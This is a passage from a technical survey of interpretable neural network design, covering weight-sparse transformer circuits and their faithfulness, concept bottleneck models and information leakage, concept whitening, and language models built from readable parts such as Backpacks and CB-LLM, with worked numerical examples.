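1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
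2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, which determines where the head attends, and the second neuron's output as its value, which is what the head copies.
3. The head copies the value to the last token. A positive number there promotes a double closing mark and a negative number promotes a single one.

Suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and the nine other tokens each get 0. The softmax then gives the opening mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of the head's attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign indicates which mark should close the string.

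OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes these connections as sufficient and necessary, meaning that the circuit still works without the rest of the model and the model fails without the circuit. The circuit's two neurons and its attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues think the connections are so few that someone could have found this circuit by tracing them, without knowing the task in advance. When they checked the nodes on all kinds of training text, only some had exactly one meaning.

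### Predicting a mistake

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets. The head containing this channel attends equally to every token so far, so it averages the detector's output, giving roughly the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. A second head responds only if this average is high enough, and then promotes the double bracket.

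Anyone who understands this method can see how to fool it. Here are some made-up cases, with a threshold of 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |

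Both tricks worked on the sparse model, and long lists caused errors even in the complete model, with nothing pruned away. This is the paper's best evidence that a circuit can describe what a model really does, because the circuit predicted errors on inputs unlike those used to find it. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so the finding carried over from the sparse model, although the dense models may fail for a different reason.

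The researchers explained three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. For the bracket circuit, they removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two activations to make up for the removal. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

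### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from the hardware. The fastest circuits on a modern AI chip multiply whole blocks of numbers, up to 128 × 256 at a time. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, only about 33 of the 32,768 weights in a block that size are nonzero. The chip's general-purpose cores can skip the zeros, but on Nvidia's H100 they are about 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models would be less efficient than one running dense models, since it would need extra wiring to route each weight separately. Training also takes extra computation because it begins with a dense model and still computes a gradient for every weight.

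The researchers also could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), still describes this as a challenge.

In a 2025 forum post with the same title as the paper, Leo Gao wrote that the method will probably never produce frontier models directly. The main hope is to train one fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and learn general lessons from it. The team has also tried linking sparse models to existing dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team writes that having to train a new model is a downside, but one worth accepting because the circuits are so clean. Sparse weights are also a simple way to rule out the interference weights that Olah and colleagues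 described.

### Circuits that the model does not use

Freezing most of a network creates a different network, which may solve the task in a way the original doesn't. Drori (2026) studied this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using sparse and dense models trained on simple stories.

The main result mostly held up when Drori counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns, so the advantage doesn't come only from counting edges. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

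Drori then gave the search a nonsense task. In the real task, the model should predict "he" after a phrase like "when Leo was tired" and "she" after the same phrase about Mia. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about ten nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but the search should not have found any circuit for it. A model contains thousands of nodes that each change the output slightly, and a search can keep the ones that happen to push towards "is" and remove the ones that would have cancelled them.

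Some nodes also changed their role. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. In another case, an attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit. Equal attention was enough in the circuit because the only values it kept were active almost only on names. Studying the circuit alone would therefore not reveal that the full model attends strongly to the name.

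The third pronoun experiment used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. Drori's largest model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on the second method. But when Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss failed on almost every same-gender prompt.

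Normalisation is part of the problem, as it was for SoLU. Suppose all the nodes in the full model together push the final vector 10 units towards the right answer, and the vector has a length of 50. After rescaling to a length of 1, the push is 0.2. A small circuit might push only 1 unit, but if its final vector has a length of 2, the push after rescaling is 0.5, so the circuit's output looks more decisive than the full model's. If both vectors were divided by 50, the circuit's push would be only 0.02.

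When Drori froze the scale in this way, the circuits became much larger. Circuits from the largest model also did better on same-gender prompts, but those from a smaller model did worse, so freezing the scale isn't a complete solution.

These results are evidence against the search for circuits, but they provide little evidence about sparse training itself. Drori also departed from OpenAI's method by setting removed nodes to zero instead of their average, because this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, although they would have required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. This criticism applies less to the bracket circuit than to most, because the full model made the errors predicted from that circuit.

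Drori proposes agreeing on a measure of faithfulness, changing the circuit search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. One candidate is causal scrubbing, which replaces each discarded node's activation with its value on some random other text. It also swaps the activations of nodes in the circuit between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. A circuit that works only when the discarded nodes' activations are held constant fails this test. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass it, and Drori suspects that it may be too strict. A search could also remove a different random set of the other nodes at each step, or have an adversary choose the set, so that no circuit can depend on one particular combination of removals.

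### Removing weights after training

Training sparse models takes so much compute that deleting most of a finished network's weights would be more convenient. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tried this on vision transformers, with safeguards against the problems Drori found. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, retrained the rest to recover accuracy, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes, such as American alligators. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. Normalisation could not amplify a circuit's activations more than it did in the full model. Before comparing the circuits' sizes, Zhang trimmed them so that each reproduced its model's decisions equally well.

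The average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and slightly more, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, in the pruned models. The pruned models' circuits had about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. The lower weight counts are therefore not evidence that the decisions had become much simpler.

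The circuits seem to be meaningful. In a model pruned without retraining, Zhang restored the missing weights inside a class's original circuit, and this recovered most of the performance lost on that class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped far less.

Zhang's result is compatible with that of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. About 99.9% of the weights in OpenAI's sparsest models are zero, and these models learn their features while the limit on nonzero weights tightens. Zhang's networks had already learned their features with every connection available. A high share of zeros therefore doesn't guarantee simple circuits, and the benefit may depend on training under the limit or on a much stricter limit than Zhang's.

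### Comparing circuits between models

Researchers who hope to learn about dense models from sparse ones need to know whether the two use similar circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that such a comparison can easily go wrong. They trained dense transformers, and sparse ones with 25% to 90% of their weights set to zero, to choose the next step in short logical proofs.

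Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit, for a dense model and for one with 75% of its weights set to zero. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.67, equivalent to sharing eight of the ten heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by head number, which favours the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. They also compared groups of connections, which had an overlap of 0.163, against 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. There was therefore little sign that the two models used the same parts.

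Other conclusions were more robust. Some proofs required two logical rules, and their circuits included nodes that were not in the circuit for either rule alone. Removing these extra nodes from the 75% sparse model reduced its accuracy on the two-rule proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the one-rule proofs stayed above 99%. So researchers can use a circuit to find nodes that matter for a particular task, even if it has almost nothing in common with another model's circuit. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers always report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties, and how much overlap they would expect by chance.

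### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can study a sparse model without extracting circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove a single weight, leave everything else in place, and see which predictions change. Since they don't freeze the rest of the network, Drori's main objections don't apply.

Individual weights in ordinary transformers can be misleading. A note in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, reports that helpful and harmful connections occur at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the model's loss by only 0.01.

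For each weight, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim collect the passages where removing it makes the most difference. A language model then writes up to 100 short programs, each a candidate description of when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To score a description, they remove the weight everywhere except where the description applies, then remove it only where the description applies.

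Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the description applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the description doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.00085, that recovers 15%. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.15, which is 0.85. A weight counts as explained if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition rules out descriptions like "always".

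The researchers tested OpenAI's sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The table gives the share of each model's nonzero weights that they could explain. In the last column, a weight counts as explained only if its average score over ten further samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
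|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The relative gap between sparse and dense models grew as the test became stricter. Among weights whose removal strongly affects the loss, the method explained 20–30% in the sparse models and 0–3% in the dense ones. The dense figure is based on very few weights, because a dense model spreads its computation over so many connections that hardly any matter much individually. But the sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with similar effects.

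Single weights sometimes reveal more than whole neurons. One neuron in the Python model appears to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the descriptions suggest that different weights handle numbers with one, two and three digits.

The exact percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the ranking of the four models stays the same. A description also covers only *when* a weight matters, not what it computes. Nearly all the descriptions concern the current token or its immediate neighbours. None covers anything like whether the text is inside an open string, which is information the model needs to close the string. Understanding how weights together produce that kind of behaviour still requires a circuit.

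## Layers of named concepts and the information that leaks past them

In a concept bottleneck model, the designer chooses what the units in one layer will mean before training, whereas even in a sparse network a researcher has to find out what each unit means afterwards. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to build one from almost any network. The designer resizes one layer to have one neuron per concept and adds a loss that compares each neuron's output with people's labels for its concept. Everything after that layer receives only the concept scores.

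As before, g is the part that scores the concepts and f is the part that computes the answer from them. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict people's concept labels, and f learns to predict the answer from those same labels.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
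- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss.

A λ of 0 gives an ordinary network, because nothing then ties the neurons to the concepts. A very large λ has much the same effect as sequential training. All three methods need concept labels for the training examples, which can be expensive, but the finished model works without them.

### Correcting a concept by hand

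Suppose a classifier has three concepts and a linear final layer with these weights:

| | Red breast | Hooked beak | Webbed feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Hawk | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Duck | −1 | −1 | 3 |

A photograph shows a robin standing on wet leaves, which the network mistakes for webbing. It gives the three concepts scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, so the final layer computes:

robin: 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.7
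hawk: −0.9 + 3 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −1.5
duck: −0.9 − 0.1 + 3 × 0.9 = 1.7

The network classifies the bird as a duck. A birdwatcher who notices the mistake can set "webbed feet" to 0. The scores then become 2.5 for robin, −0.6 for hawk and −1.0 for duck, so the network classifies the bird as a robin.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. Before any corrections, the errors were:

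| Training | X-rays (typical error, grades 0 to 3) | Birds (wrong species) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

This was encouraging in 2020, because ordinary networks had overtaken earlier models of this kind years before. The bottleneck also made concepts easier to read. When the researchers used a linear classifier to recover the bird attributes from an ordinary network, it got about 9% wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. When they changed the backgrounds that went with each species, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models.

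Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models didn't improve much until the researchers corrected several groups of attributes. Even this result is optimistic, because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same labels and assumed that experts make no mistakes.

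Corrections helped most after independent training, in which f had learned from true labels. They worked less well in the joint bird model, partly because its final layer received raw scores with no fixed range, so it wasn't obvious what number should mean "present". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the scores in training. Converting the scores to probabilities made corrections work better but raised the error from 19.9% to 22.4%. In a joint x-ray model with a λ of only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse, so the concept neurons must have been carrying something other than the concepts.

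### How a score of 0.83 can contain the answer

A bird either has a red breast or doesn't, but the network's score for "red breast" can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish robins from bullfinches using this concept alone. Both birds have red breasts, so the concept is useless. But if g gives robins a score of 0.83 and bullfinches a score of 0.87, f can compute

100 × (c − 0.85)

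which is −2 for robins and 2 for bullfinches. A person would read both scores as "probably has a red breast" and would not notice that the second decimal place identifies the species. This is leakage: information about the answer passes through the concept units beyond what the concepts mean.

Joint training encourages such a code because, compared with giving both birds 0.85, it raises the average concept loss by only about 0.0003 while reducing the answer loss from 0.69 to 0.13. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model used a λ of 0.01, which makes the concept loss count for even less. The code also causes corrections to produce wrong answers. If a person confirms that a robin has a red breast by setting the score to 1, f computes 15 and outputs "bullfinch" with high confidence.

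*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how a network could encode a label in its scores for two concepts. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, but the network could score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs. To understand the answer, a user would then have to know how that particular network encodes the label.

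Soon after the original paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post hoc tools to trace concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. It attributed the extra information to joint training, so a possible fix is to train g before exposing it to the final task.

### Leakage without an incentive

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this doesn't solve the problem. They used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false. They trained g on these concepts, froze it, and then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using g's scores. The concepts contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so f should have been right 50% of the time,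 but it was right 69%.

The scores depend on how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5, which varies with the digit's shape. A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, for example. So g reveals something about the shape even though nobody trained it to.

In another experiment, the concepts were meaningless. Each one divided the images into two groups with a randomly placed plane in the space of pixel values. Mahinpei and colleagues again predicted whether digits were even, using either the true yes-or-no labels for these concepts or g's scores:

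| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no labels | Accuracy with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Scores for 100 meaningless concepts gave nearly the same accuracy as the pixels themselves, which gave 99%. A bottleneck model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task. A model may diagnose Parkinson's disease accurately from a score for "increased tremors" even if tremors are only a weak sign of the disease in the data.

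The researchers also tested what happens when a concept is missing. Their task depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, and the answer was yes if at least two were true. Two of the facts agree half the time, which settles the answer. Someone who knows only those two has to guess the rest of the time, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. A jointly trained model with units for only two of the facts was right more than 90% of the time, because both units also carried information about the third.

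In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, adding a spare unit to capture whatever the concepts leave out did not stop the named units from leaking, and the spare unit did not reliably learn the missing fact. The units mixed some information even when each of the three facts had its own labelled unit.

### What each repair gives up

The most direct fix is to round the scores so that f receives only yes or no. Both 0.83 and 0.87 become 1, which removes the code for robins and bullfinches. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data with deliberately uninformative concepts. Accuracy was high with ordinary scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should. These hard concepts can't hide information in decimals, but the experiment with random planes shows that a large enough set of yes-or-no answers can still describe an image in unintended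 ways.

Hard concepts usually make a model less accurate, and Havasi and colleagues give two reasons for this. One is that the concepts may not cover everything relevant to the answer. They measure this with a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where I(y; c) is how much the concepts reveal about the answer, and I(y; c, x) is how much the concepts and the input reveal together. In the task with three facts, knowing two of them settles the answer half the time and reveals nothing the rest of the time. That is half a bit of information out of one bit, so C is 0.5.

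When the named concepts don't cover everything the task requires, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of yes-or-no units with no assigned meaning. They also train a small network to estimate the side channel's values from the concepts, so a user can get a prediction from the concepts alone and see how much the side channel matters.

The other reason is that most models predict each concept separately. If a blurry animal has a 50% chance of having fur and a 50% chance of having scales, separate predictions imply a 25% chance that it has both. Havasi and colleagues instead predict the concepts one after another, so that after choosing "fur" the network can rule out "scales". They report that these two changes make hard bottlenecks about as accurate as leaky ones, and that the hard bottlenecks' concepts are much more accurate and respond much better to corrections.

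However, a side channel makes the explanation incomplete and can interfere with corrections, as Koh and colleagues pointed out. Suppose one of the unnamed units also detects webbed feet. The birdwatcher can set the named concept to 0, but the network still has evidence for "duck".

A third approach, concept embeddings, represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. Gao and colleagues note that this can capture nuances such as a word's different meanings. But a list of numbers can also carry more hidden information than a single score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that models with concept embeddings may be even less interpretable than ordinary bottleneck models for this reason, and that every such design is still limited by the set of concepts it uses.

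### Measuring leakage

Researchers have recently tried to measure leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible using only the true concepts. By this measure, Mahinpei and colleagues' digit model leaked 19 percentage points, the difference between 69% and 50%. The definition is simple, but it can miss leakage in a model that makes many other mistakes. If the model for the three-fact task had been right 74% of the time, its measured leakage would have been zero even if it had used leaked information to reach that accuracy.

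This definition makes an exception for side channels because a model with one can legitimately beat the limit, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats side channels as a direct route for leakage. Readers therefore need to check which definition each leakage figure uses before comparing two of them.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) used two measures based on information instead of accuracy. One is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. The other is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other. The results, from one training run per design, were:

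| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Concept embeddings leaked about twice as much as an ordinary bottleneck, which fits the argument against them. The energy-based design has a very low leakage score because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low score is therefore a good result only when the network uses its concepts to predict the answer.

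*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage as a kind of shortcut that networks take when the concepts leave out some of what the input reveals about the answer. If so, the best remedy is a better list of concepts, which has to come from people who know the subject. Some methods turn a layer of a trained network into a bottleneck, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions one that needs concept labels for only a small part of the data.

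### Rotating a layer instead of narrowing it

Concept whitening gives some of a layer's axes names without forcing the prediction to pass through them. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, designed it to replace batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that rescales each filter's output. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the work on ProtoPNet.)

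The replacement first whitens the layer's activations, shifting and mixing them so that every axis has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two axes are correlated. Whitened data stays white under any rotation, so the designer is free to choose one. This freedom makes the axes of some layers meaningless, but here the designer uses it to assign concepts to axes. The method picks the rotation that maximizes the average activation of each concept's examples along that concept's axis.

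Suppose that after whitening, pictures of aeroplanes average (0.6, 0.8) and pictures of beds average (−0.8, 0.6). Rotating the axes to point in these two directions turns the averages into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first axis stands for aeroplanes and the second for beds. Training alternates between the network's ordinary task and this rotation, updating the rotation once every 20 batches. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main one doesn't need concept labels.

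Chen and colleagues took four networks that recognised types of scene, replaced one normalisation layer in each with a concept whitening layer, and trained them for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and two of the networks improved slightly. In an ordinary network, the activations for different concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.74. Concept whitening reduced this to 0.05.

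The method also shows how a concept develops from layer to layer. In one network, the "aeroplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background in the second layer, and to aeroplanes by the sixteenth.

Accuracy holds up because the layer loses no information. Chen and colleagues named only three to seven axes at a time, and the rest of the network could still use all the others. Setting the "aeroplane" axis to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will ignore the aeroplane. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method sheds light on a network without fully explaining its computation.

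Even the named axes can leak information about other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network to decide whether a digit was less than 4, with axes for "is a 1" and "is a 2". They could predict either concept, and also "is a 3", from any of the axes. Whitening removes correlation between the axes, but this doesn't make them independent. If u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then u and u² have zero correlation, although u determines u². Each axis in a convolutional network is also a whole map, and the method aligns only a one-number summary of it, while later layers receive the full map, which can contain much more information.

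### Three premises for a readable model

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, try to derive designs like these from a general theory. They imagine a user who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time to think, and propose that a model is interpretable to this user under three premises:

1. The model and the user agree on what each concept means. If the user thinks one apple is rounder than another, the model must give it a higher score for "round". The exact scores don't matter.
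2. The output depends only on the concepts. Turning an apple upside down changes neither its size nor its roundness, so it must not change the prediction.
3. The model combines concepts in a way the user can follow, such as a weighted sum. A rule with a thousand conditions would fail.

For each premise, they define a violation, a quantity that is zero when the premise holds. For the second premise, they compare the input directions that change the concepts fastest with those that change the output fastest. With one concept and one output, the violation is 1 − cos² θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. If the concept changes fastest along (1, 0) and the output along (0.6, 0.8), then cos θ = 0.6 and the violation is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

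When Barbiero and colleagues applied this measure to the reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 writes before answering, the violation was consistently above 0.8. In Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in concept layer, it was below 0.1 once they included the 500 or so most active concepts.

Many developers save money by having a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, label concepts for them. To check the first premise, Barbiero and colleagues showed three such models pictures of a digit in increasingly strong shades of red. All three often got the order wrong, and two could change their answer when the researchers swapped the pictures. For one of these two, the researchers fixed the ranking without any training by matching each picture to the most similar of a series of ordered examples.

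### A penalty or a guarantee

A designer can add the three quantities to the loss as penalties. This works for any architecture that can learn by gradient descent, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the training data. In one small experiment, Barbiero and colleagues penalised violations of the second premise at a single point. After about 1,000 passes through the data, the output depended on the concept near that point but not elsewhere.

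Alternatively, the designer can build the constraint into the architecture. If the output is f(c(x)) and f has no other input, the second premise holds for every possible x. But the designer then has to rebuild the particular network so that no information bypasses the concept layer, and then train it. The version of the method that carries over most easily between architectures therefore lacks this guarantee.

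The guarantee also covers only what the output depends on, not what the concepts mean. Barbiero and colleagues propose an architecture for the first premise, but their proof covers only the pairs of examples used to construct it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet found an efficient way to build the premise into a large model.

The premises don't rule out leakage either. Suppose the classifier that gives robins 0.83 and bullfinches 0.87 for "red breast" gives much lower scores to birds without red breasts. If people label the concept only as present or absent, the classifier correctly ranks every pair of birds whose labels differ. Its output depends only on the concept score and is easy to follow. It therefore satisfies all three premises, even though the second decimal place of the score reveals the species. In their own language models, Barbiero and colleagues prevented such leakage by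 training the final layer on true concept labels, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training.

### Is the loss of accuracy an artefact of design?

The boldest claim in *The Standard Interpretable Model* is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is only an artefact of how people design models. This doesn't apply to strict bottlenecks. Since a model computes its concepts from the input, they can't contain more information about the answer than the input does, and they usually contain less. Barbiero and colleagues get round this by adding a residual, r, which is a side channel with extra rules:

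output = F(c) + r(x)

The first rule, isolation, is that F trains on its own loss and r learns only to correct F's errors, without influencing F. Switching off r then leaves exactly the model that training F alone would have produced. The second rule, consistency, is that changing a concept has the same effect on the full output as on F. In the first bird example, lowering "red breast" from 0.9 to 0 would reduce the robin score by 2.7 with or without the residual.

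To test the idea, they trained five small language models on children's stories, with 623 automatically extracted concepts. An ordinary model had 4.2 million parameters, and the others had between 4.9 and 9.8 million. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better.

The concepts-only model had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary one. Adding a residual closed most of this gap, and the design with isolation and consistency did best of the four concept models. Consistency seems to have helped with control as well. With an unrestricted residual, changing a concept had only about a third of its effect in the concepts-only model. With isolation and consistency, the effect was about twice as large as with the unrestricted residual, and it was the same whether the residual was on or off.

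These results support the weaker claim that a developer can attach a readable part to a small language model, keep most of the model's accuracy, and still use the concepts to steer it. But when the researchers switched off the residual in their best model, its perplexity returned to about the level of the concepts-only model, so the good predictions depend on the part that nobody can read. The full model also violates the second premise, since r can change the output while every concept stays the same. The trade-off remains, but it now concerns how much of the output the concepts explain.

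A model can satisfy both rules even if its concepts matter little. The earlier robin classifier, with the score c + 9z, could do so because changing c has the same effect whatever z is, and a developer could train the two terms separately.

The comparison is not quite even, because the best concept model had about 40% more parameters than the ordinary model. The stories also used a vocabulary of only 2,000 tokens, so it is hard to tell from this test how many concepts a general-purpose language model would need to work without most of its residual.

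## Language models whose output is a sum of readable parts

A strict bottleneck of named concepts rarely carries enough information for a language model to choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Some designers instead make the model's final vector a sum in which some terms have a known meaning. This works because the last step of most language models is linear. The score of token y is h · W_y, where h is the final vector and W is a table with one row per token. If h is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the parts' contributions.

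Suppose a model builds a two-dimensional h from two concepts and a remainder:

h = 0.9 × cooking + 0.5 × France + remainder

If cooking is (2, 0), France is (0, 2) and the remainder is (0.2, −0.4), then h is (2, 0.6). With a row of (1, 1) for "baguette" and (1, −0.5) for "burger", the scores are:

| Part | "baguette" | "burger" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| France | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Remainder | −0.2 | 0.4 |
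| Total | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The gap of 0.9 makes "baguette" about 2.5 times as likely as "burger". Cooking contributes most to both scores but doesn't affect the choice between them. Removing France would change the scores to 1.6 for "baguette" and 2.2 for "burger", so "burger" would become more likely.

This arithmetic is exact for any vectors that add up to h, even if no one can interpret them. The explanation is therefore only as good as the meanings assigned to the parts, and it is incomplete if the remainder is large.

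### Several fixed vectors for each word

In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) build the sum from the words in the text. Each word in the vocabulary has 16 sense vectors, which are the same in every context. A transformer reads the text so far and gives each sense vector of each word in it a weight of zero or more. The final vector is the weighted sum.

Suppose one sense of "nurse", at a weight of 1, adds 2 to the score of "she" and subtracts 1 from the score of "he". At a weight of 0.5, it adds 1 and subtracts 0.5. The context sets the weight and can strengthen or weaken this effect, but it can't reverse it because weights are never negative.

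The researchers read a sense vector by listing the words whose scores it raises most. One sense of "science" promotes "fiction" and "denial", another promotes "replication", and another promotes "settled". Nobody labelled these senses, and they don't match dictionary senses. But a sense with a given number often plays a similar role for many words. Sense 12, for example, usually promotes words related to the one it belongs to.

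The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer that computes the weights. It predicted web text as well as an ordinary transformer of 124 million parameters (perplexity of 20.1 against 20.2). It did better on a test that requires remembering earlier text (37.5% against 34.9%) and worse on a test of grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). The readable senses therefore added 46 million parameters, and the Backpacks also took longer to train. Having several senses per word was essential, since a smaller model had a perplexity of 38.6 with one sense per word and 24.1 with 64.

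Sense 10 of many job titles carries gender stereotypes. After prompts like "My CEO said that", the model's favoured pronoun was on average 4.3 times as likely as the other. Setting sense 10 to zero reduced this ratio to 2.9, and choosing the best reduction for each job reduced it to 2.2. A comparable edit to an ordinary transformer only reduced its ratio from 7.0 to 6.7. Setting sense 10 to zero works in every context, but the remaining ratio of 2.9 means that much of the bias must come from elsewhere in the model.

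Hewitt and colleagues believe that no architecture is inherently interpretable, including Backpacks. Each sense affects the score of every word in the vocabulary, so a list of its top words shows only part of what it does. The weights on the senses come from an ordinary transformer, so a reader can see that a sense of "nurse" favoured "she", but not why the transformer gave that sense so much weight.

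The design doesn't depend on a transformer. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a state-space model could compute the weights instead, though they did not test this. They also did not test larger models or languages other than English. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) later applied the design to Chinese characters.

### Concept units beside unlabelled ones

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, use named concepts instead of word senses. One version of their design, CB-LLM, classifies text, and another writes it.

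For the classifier, ChatGPT lists concepts that suggest each category, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A smaller model then scores how well each concept matches each training text, and the network's concept units learn to reproduce these scores. On four datasets, the classifier's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary model's.

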